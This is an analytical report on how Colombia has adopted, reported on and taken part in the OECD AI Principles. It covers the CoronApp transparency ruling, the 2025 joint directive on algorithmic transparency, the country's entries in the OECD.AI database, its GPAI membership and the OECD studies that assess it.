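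The guide lists the OECD principles first among its international references, followed by those of a United Nations advisory body, UNESCO and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. The order indicates little about influence, since the OECD principles get about a page and the UNESCO Recommendation several. UNESCO also supplied the method for the diagnosis behind the guide, an assessment of how ready Colombia was to apply UNESCO's principles. That assessment found an urgent need for new rules, including a revision of the 2012 data protection law and guidelines for classifying and supervising AI risks in each sector.

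The Presidency describes the guide as an indispensable step towards binding regulation of AI. Guío Español had justified the ethical framework in roughly the same way five years earlier. The worked example in the annex, a system for deciding the order of surgical operations, is based on the experience of Britain's National Health Service. A case from a Colombian hospital or ministry would have been better evidence that the principles can change practice there.

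Binding rules depend largely on Congress. At least seven AI bills came before it in the 2023–24 session, some based on levels of risk, some on self-regulation and some on particular uses of the technology. CONPES took their number and variety as a sign that the country had not agreed on its priorities. The government introduced its own risk-based bill in July 2025, but as of March 2026 Colombia still had no comprehensive law on AI.

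### CoronApp and the transparency principle

The strongest transparency duties in Colombia came from a court case about CoronApp, the government's mobile app for the Covid-19 pandemic. The app tracked users' locations, used Bluetooth to detect contact with infected people and let users report their own and their families' health. On 6 August 2020 a citizen, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía, asked the National Digital Agency for the app's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. The agency refused, citing copyright and users' privacy. It also said the app was unfinished because it was still changing.

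Upegui Mejía filed a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, and lost in two lower courts in early 2021. On 26 February 2025 the Corte Constitucional reversed those decisions. OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that the Court ordered the disclosure of CoronApp's code. Under Colombia's 2014 transparency law, a public body that withholds information must show that disclosure would cause present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest. The Court held that the authorities had not shown this. The code was separate from the users' data, which the authorities could protect by other means. The Court also noted that Germany, India and other countries had published their own apps' code.

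The Court cited the OECD Recommendation only as support, as an example of "soft law" (non-binding commitments) that Colombia had accepted and that favours openness about these systems. The Court's paraphrase follows the 2024 wording, including the proviso "where feasible and useful". That would not have been enough for Upegui Mejía, because an agency could reply that disclosure was not feasible, and the OECD's transparency principle does not mention source code. The UNESCO Recommendation, which the Court cited next, was more useful to him because it says that serious threats to human rights may require sharing code or datasets. The legal test came from the transparency law and the constitutional right to public information, not from either Recommendation, and the Court would very probably have reached the same result if Colombia had never adhered to the OECD Recommendation.

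The ruling's fourth order gave the authorities six months to issue minimum standards of algorithmic transparency for the state. In response, the inspector general's office and the ombudsman issued a joint directive, *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo, 2025), on 30 September 2025. It covers all branches and levels of government, as well as private organisations that perform public functions.

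The directive requires these bodies to publish the name, purpose and developer of each AI or automated decision system, the kinds of data it uses and a contact for objections. Stricter duties apply to systems that, for example, allocate benefits, predict crime, profile people or diagnose disease. The responsible body must publish the general criteria behind these systems' decisions, the measures against risk and the main findings of an impact analysis carried out before deployment. A public body that uses a chatbot must tell people so before the conversation starts.

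Several of these duties closely match the OECD's item 1.3, especially those on chatbots and objections. The OECD contributed part of the vocabulary and the justification. The Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo cite Colombia's 2019 adherence among their grounds, describe the ethical framework as a development of the Recommendation, and use the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. But they took their definition of automated decision systems from Canada and their account of explainability from draft UNESCO guidelines for courts. The duty to issue standards came from the Constitutional Court.

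The directive reaches the second level because it gives specific duties to identifiable bodies. It came too late for CoronApp, because the Court ruled more than four years after the request, when public scrutiny could no longer improve the government's pandemic response. For other systems, evidence may come from an annual survey that every body under the directive must complete. The inspector general's office, the ombudsman and the National Digital Agency must publish the results as open data each March. The survey covers basic facts, impact analyses and measures against risk, so outsiders could compare answers from year to year and see whether public bodies are changing their systems or only describing them.

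## Colombia's part in OECD work on AI

Colombia can take part in the OECD's work on AI by reporting its policies, supplying experts, voting as a member and being a subject of OECD studies. The evidence is best for reporting. Colombia clearly could supply experts and vote, but there is very little evidence of what Colombians did with that access.

### Reporting to OECD.AI

The OECD.AI observatory opened in February 2020 and includes a database of national AI policies, which the OECD treats as its main tool for tracking how countries implement the Recommendation. In its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD said that twice a year it invites a national contact point in each participating jurisdiction to report new developments through a structured survey, with fields such as a policy's description, budget and target groups. By January 2024, the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions,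 of which the 46 Adherents and the European Union had reported 850.

Colombia's entry for CONPES 3975, which the OECD database lists as *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, links the policy to four of the ten principles: inclusive growth (1.1), the digital ecosystem (2.2), the policy environment (2.3) and skills and work (2.4). Three of these are recommendations to governments, which fits the policy's main concerns. The entry's background text mentions an ethical framework for responsible AI, but the entry does not link to the principles on human rights, transparency, safety or accountability, so someone searching the database for policies on transparency would not find it. It also omits the principles on research, although CONPES 3975 ordered a permanent funding line for it, and on international co-operation, although one of the policy's actions was about tracking OECD standards.

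According to the entry, nobody had evaluated the policy. That was reasonable when the entry was last updated, on 5 September 2022, because the final actions were not due until December. But the entry was still in use in April 2024, when the OECD's *AI in Colombia* page still presented CONPES 3975 as the national strategy, more than a year after its actions were supposed to have ended.

The entry's budget, "1M-5M" a year with no currency given, is harder to reconcile with the policy. Pesos would not make sense, since five million is little more than a thousand dollars. The currency is probably the euro, which a later Colombian entry in the same database uses for the same field.

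The cost table that CONPES approved is in millions of pesos. BNamericas' *Colombia releases AI policy to boost ethical use of the technology* put the cost of the 2025 policy at nearly 480 billion pesos, or 126 million US dollars, which implies a rough exchange rate of 3,800 pesos to the dollar.

| Year | Cost of CONPES 3975 (million pesos) | Rough equivalent (million US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24,398 | 6.4 |
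| 2020 | 58,736 | 15.4 |
| 2021 | 21,333 | 5.6 |
| 2022 | 17,152 | 4.5 |

These figures are approximate because exchange rates moved during those years, and a euro was usually worth slightly more than a dollar. Still, the planned cost for 2020 was around three times the top of the range, and only the costs for 2021 and 2022 were within or close to the range. The contact point may have counted only spending on AI, which would be sensible, but nobody can check this because the cost table has no separate figure for AI.

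### Colombia's current entries

Colombia has since reported its second AI policy, CONPES 4144, to the OECD. The OECD's entry, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (IA)*, describes the policy's aim as maximising Colombia's capabilities for research, development, adoption and ethical and sustainable use of AI in strategic social, economic and environmental matters. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Colombia* lists the policy first, followed by a research roadmap, the national digital strategy, a system for detecting anomalies in health claims, and Bogotá's guidelines for public bodies.

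In mid-2026, the database contained at least 17 Colombian initiatives, not counting the old entry for CONPES 3975. Several date from the years of that policy, including a dashboard on applying the ethical principles, the mission of AI experts, an AI office and observatory, and a plan for transferring AI knowledge. The database also has entries for national AI centres and a policy on digital trust and security.

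Not all 17 initiatives are AI policies. One is a bill that had not become law. Another is a committee on technology within the national competitiveness system, and the digital security strategy is only partly about AI. RADAR, the health-claims system, is software that flags unusual payments for a person to review. Cali's entry is an AI tool, paid for by a grant from a Japanese fund, that helps staff at a city service counter answer questions about municipal procedures. This tool counts as one initiative, as does a national policy with 106 actions.

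### What self-reported entries can show

The entries are good evidence that a government presents something as AI policy, and they often include the responsible body and the starting year. They also show that reporting continues, since Colombia's contact point added the government's AI bill on 30 April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Bill in Colombia* (2026). The government had introduced the bill nine months earlier, so the database can be well out of date even when a contact point is active.

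OECD analysts also edit the entries, but they can still be incomplete. For example, the contact point added an entry for the OECD's *Roadmap for the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (2025) in July 2025, and an analyst updated it on 25 December. The description was still "To be determined" after the update, although the entry had a budget of four million euros a year and a link to the science ministry's announcement of the finished roadmap.

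More generally, an OECD.AI entry does not show whether a government carried out a policy or whether the policy worked. The Elliott School of International Affairs' *Analysis finds most countries are failing to report* summarises a study by Aaronson, who examined 814 initiatives from 62 countries on OECD.AI. Less than one percent had been evaluated. She also found that what governments reported to the OECD sometimes differed from what they published on their own websites. In some cases there was no evidence of government action, and some links did not work. The lack of an evaluation for CONPES 3975 was therefore normal, and the OECD's main source on implementation had almost no information on results from any country.

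### Colombian experts

The expert group that scoped the principles in 2018 and 2019 included nobody from a Colombian institution. In February 2020, the OECD launched the larger and more permanent OECD.AI Network of Experts (ONE AI). This informal group of people from governments, companies, universities and civil society advises the OECD. By early 2024 it had more than 400 members and six working groups, on risk and accountability, AI incidents, computing and climate, the future of AI, an AI index, and data and privacy.

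It is unclear which Colombians have belonged to the network or what they contributed to its reports. Colombia's own mission of AI experts, which is easily confused with the network, advised the Colombian government.

There is better evidence that the OECD influenced Colombia than the reverse. Someone who had worked on Colombia's AI policy wrote on OECD.AI, the OECD's own AI policy observatory, that the observatory was a way to show the world the country's ethical framework and its government task force on AI. The writer also said the observatory had made it "a lot easier" to persuade the Colombian government and CAF, the development bank, that the project would make a real difference.

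This is one participant's account on the OECD's own website, so it is likely to be favourable. CONPES had ordered the framework in November 2019, three months before the observatory opened, so the observatory cannot explain that original decision. It could still plausibly have helped the project win support and money in 2020, an effect that a database of policies would not record.

### Colombia's vote on the revisions

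As a member, Colombia had a vote in the Council on the revisions of November 2023 and May 2024 and was entitled to a seat on the committees that prepared them, where most of the detailed work took place. In 2022, the OECD's Digital Policy Committee created the Working Party on AI Governance, a body of government delegates that oversees work on the Recommendation. According to the background note in the current edition of the Recommendation, the committee approved the new definition of an AI system at a joint meeting with the working party on 16 October 2023. The Council adopted it three weeks later. For the 2024 revision, the committee wrote the five-year report on implementation and proposed changes to the text through the working party.

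Colombia's role in these meetings is unknown. The background note and the five-year report do not attribute any of the new wording to a particular delegation. When the OECD explained the 2024 changes, it mostly pointed to large economies. It linked the references to privacy and disinformation partly to G7 priorities, and the privacy change also to the draft EU AI Act and US guidance on managing AI risks. It linked the new text on overriding or shutting down harmful systems to the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Colombia may still have influenced the revisions, since delegates can shape a text without public credit, but there is no good reason to think it did.

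The five-year report also drew on a questionnaire that the OECD sent to the working party's delegates in December 2023. Most respondents described the effects of adhering as positive, and some said the values-based principles were difficult to turn into practical measures. Colombia had that difficulty, but the OECD did not name the respondents, so the comment may have come from others. The sample was also small, with only 17 respondents, out of 46 Adherents, answering the question on the opportunities of generative AI.

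Digital Policy Alert lists Colombia among 38 "implementers" of the May 2024 version of the Principles. Those 38 countries are exactly the members of the OECD, so Colombia's inclusion does not show what it has implemented.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Colombia is also a member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international group started by Canada and France that runs research and pilot projects on responsible AI. Colombia was not one of the 15 founding members in 2020. It joined as an OECD member when GPAI and the OECD merged their work into a single partnership, under the GPAI name, at a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024. The OECD (2024) announced that the partnership would initially include all OECD members and all existing GPAI countries, 44 in total.

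The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists Colombia among 46 member countries, alongside the European Union. New applicants must adhere to the Recommendation, show that they actively promote responsible AI, be able to nominate qualified experts and pay 20,000 euros a year. Existing members must also agree to admit them. Adherence alone does not make a country a member. Peru and Romania adhered on the same day as Colombia, and neither is on the list.

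Colombia has the same formal standing in GPAI as the other members. A Council of ministers sets the general direction. A Plenary meets twice a year to approve the work programme, endorse policy documents and decide on new members. Admission requires consensus, so Colombia could in principle block an applicant. Between meetings, a Steering Group of interested member countries and other representatives prepares proposals. A seat on it would be a better sign of active involvement than membership of GPAI, but it is unclear whether Colombia has one. Colombia can also contribute specialists to GPAI's community of more than 500 experts.

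### What OECD studies found about Colombia

*State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021) was the OECD's first study of implementation. It covered only the five recommendations to governments, so it did not test whether AI systems in Colombia or elsewhere were fair or transparent. The OECD (2021) described the study's sources as discussions in the expert network and a policy database it ran with the European Commission.

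A second study, in 2023, included examples for all ten principles. The OECD based it on initiatives that countries had reported to OECD.AI by May of that year. The entry for CONPES 3975 was eight months old by then and contained no results. Both studies were useful for comparing approaches but, much like the database, could not independently confirm that a government had done what it reported.

A 2022 study by the OECD and CAF on AI in Latin American and Caribbean governments gave the most favourable assessment of Colombia. According to Infobae's *OECD highlights artificial intelligence implementation process in Colombia* (2022), the study recognised Colombia as a regional leader in promoting public-sector accountability and in creating multidisciplinary teams for AI projects. It also credited Colombia as the first country to publish its proposed principles for comment, and praised its mission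 of AI experts. The principles were the non-binding ethical framework, although Infobae called them "regulations".

This praise deserves some caution. CAF, one of the two organisations behind the study, had commissioned the draft framework, so it was helping to assess a project it had paid for. Publishing a draft for comment is also a modest achievement if officials do not act on the comments. Colombia may well have been ahead of its neighbours, but that is weaker evidence of whether its agencies were using AI responsibly.

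The study gave Colombia good marks but was less positive about the region as a whole. The OECD found that the region's governments had no collective vision for AI, although they already worked together on digital government through a regional network. It suggested that a regional instrument could align their activities and would reflect the OECD principle on international co-operation.

In its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD mentioned Colombia three times but gave no results for the work it cited. Under item 1.1, it gave the example of Colombia's coordination bodies, which align AI policy between national and local government and advise companies and universities. Under item 2.2, it cited the country's work on accessible data infrastructure, and under item 2.3, it listed Colombia's ethical framework among guidelines "largely aligned" with the OECD principles.

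The OECD named Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye as countries whose national strategies draw on the principles, but not Colombia. Elsewhere it said that Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Mexico and others had used the principles in guidelines or policy discussions. Yet CONPES 3975 cites the Recommendation and required an ethical framework that followed it. Colombia was probably omitted because the OECD relied on what Adherents had reported, so the omission is weak evidence that Colombia used the principles less than the countries on the list.

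The report's general conclusions are no more informative about Colombia, because the OECD did not rate individual countries. It concluded that the evidence indicated progress by Adherents on each of the ten principles. Much of that evidence was the number and variety of initiatives, including more than 300 linked to inclusive growth and about 400 to the digital ecosystem. The OECD was preparing detailed national AI reviews at the time, but the two it listed were of Germany and Egypt.

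More recent OECD work has put greater emphasis on practical help. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes guidance, real examples and policy options meant to help governments put AI principles into practice. Adherents had asked for this kind of support in the 2023 questionnaire, and Colombia could use it for the ethical guidance and governance model planned in CONPES 4144. But the toolkit does not assess the countries that use it, so a review of Colombia like those planned for Germany and Egypt would show more about what its AI policies have achieved, particularly if the reviewers examined AI systems in use and did not rely on the government's own entries.
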